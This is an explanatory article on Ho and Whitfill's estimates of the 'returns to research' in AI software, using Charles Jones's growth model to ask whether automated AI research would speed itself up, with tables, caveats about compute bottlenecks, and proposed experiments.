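Data and theory are both weak on how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, which matters a great deal for long-range forecasts. Such systems might find better training methods, which would produce more capable AI researchers, and so on. Some people expect years of progress in a single year from better software alone. Others think that good ideas will become too hard to find, or that a lack of hardware for experiments will stop the process.

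Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined the evidence for Epoch AI. They used a model that the economist Charles Jones developed to explain growth in the whole economy. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation for the same performance, and let F be the amount of research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

growth rate of A = F^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill call the ratio r = λ/β the *returns to research*. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient.

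Once AI does the research, twice as efficient software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If research effort doubles as a result, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of further improvements slows it by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the one before if λ/β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The table shows the length of later doublings compared with the first, if β is 1.

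| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 0.29 times as long |
| 1 | equally long | equally long |
| 0.96 | 1.03 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 0.32 | 1.6 times as long | 70 times as long |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first one, much as in the faster curve of *AI 2027*. If r is 0.96, progress would slow so gradually that people might not notice for years.

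#### Estimating r

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill used figures from OpenAI and other sources for the period after ChatGPT's release.

| Input | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency growth | 1.1 | About 3-fold a year |
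| Research compute growth | 1.3 | About 3.7-fold a year |
| Labour growth | 0.85 | About 2.3-fold a year |
| Compute's share of research effort | 0.67 | From estimates of 0.59 to 0.75 |

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly increase. Weighting compute and labour by their shares gives

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96.

This is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in any input could change the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, but with very wide ranges.

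These calculations treat research effort as if it doubled whenever the number of AI researchers doubled. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and the question is what happens without more hardware. In a simple model where the two inputs can partly replace each other, doubling the researchers while compute stays fixed raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.33, or about 1.26. The value to compare with 1 is then

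0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32.

Under this assumption, the original r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate itself. If researchers and compute replace each other less easily than this, the shortage of hardware eventually stops acceleration whatever the value of r. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu could not settle how easily one can replace the other. It found that they were good substitutes in one version of the analysis, but strong complements, each of little use without the other, in a version that accounted for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest models.

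#### What is wrong with the data and the model

The figures for research effort leave out a great deal. Counting only OpenAI's staff and computers excludes work by academics whose ideas the company uses. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a kind of connection between layers that came from research on images. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would raise r. If total research effort grew at 0.9 instead of 1.15, r would be 1.22.

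Software efficiency is just as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. The benchmark analysis by Ho, Denain and colleagues gave a sixfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one, which raises r to 1.56, or 0.51 after the adjustment for compute. Its highest estimate, a 50-fold gain, raises r to 3.4, or 1.12 after the adjustment. Published estimates are therefore compatible with r being above or below 1, though most of this range is below 1 if compute is a bottleneck.

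The model itself has problems that better data would not fix. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated research might increase effort by several powers of ten in a few years. The model also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Finally, the model includes the number of researchers but has no good way to represent how smart they are, even though a few systems much smarter than any person might contribute more than infinitely many copies of GPT-2, which would contribute very little.

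#### Experiments that could help

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics, and that experiments would now be more useful. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, dividing r by three would be too pessimistic about self-acceleration. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, since small experiments help only if their results carry over.

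Another experiment would change the algorithm and the training data separately to measure how much recent progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion of software progress less likely. The result would not be decisive, because AI systems can also improve data by filtering it, checking it or writing new problems.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford. Experiments also differ from the event they are supposed to predict. A trial with a few dozen human researchers might show how they respond to having a tenth of the compute, but not what a million AI researchers would do with a fixed amount.

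One reader liked the idea of replacing abstract argument with science but doubted that these were the right experiments. He found it hard to imagine useful data that machine learning research didn't already cover. He would rather study the tasks AI must master before it can do research alone, and the obstacles to automating them. His questions included whether AI can learn from few examples, handle unfamiliar problems and keep learning while it works, and whether there are enough recordings of people doing research to train on.

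His questions are about an earlier stage of the process. The calculation of r assumes that AI can already do the research, so it doesn't estimate when that will happen. But studying obstacles would not show how fast progress would be after AI had overcome them. Machine learning papers routinely compare methods, but they rarely assign budgets to researchers at random, so existing work probably can't replace that experiment.

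AI companies could provide some of the missing data without an experiment. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies monitor, in a standard format, how much of their research AI automates, and suggest that a share above 50% should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away. The researchers recognise that no company may want to be the only one publishing such figures. To estimate r, forecasters would also need to know how much more research AI was doing, how much compute it was using and how quickly software was improving as a result.
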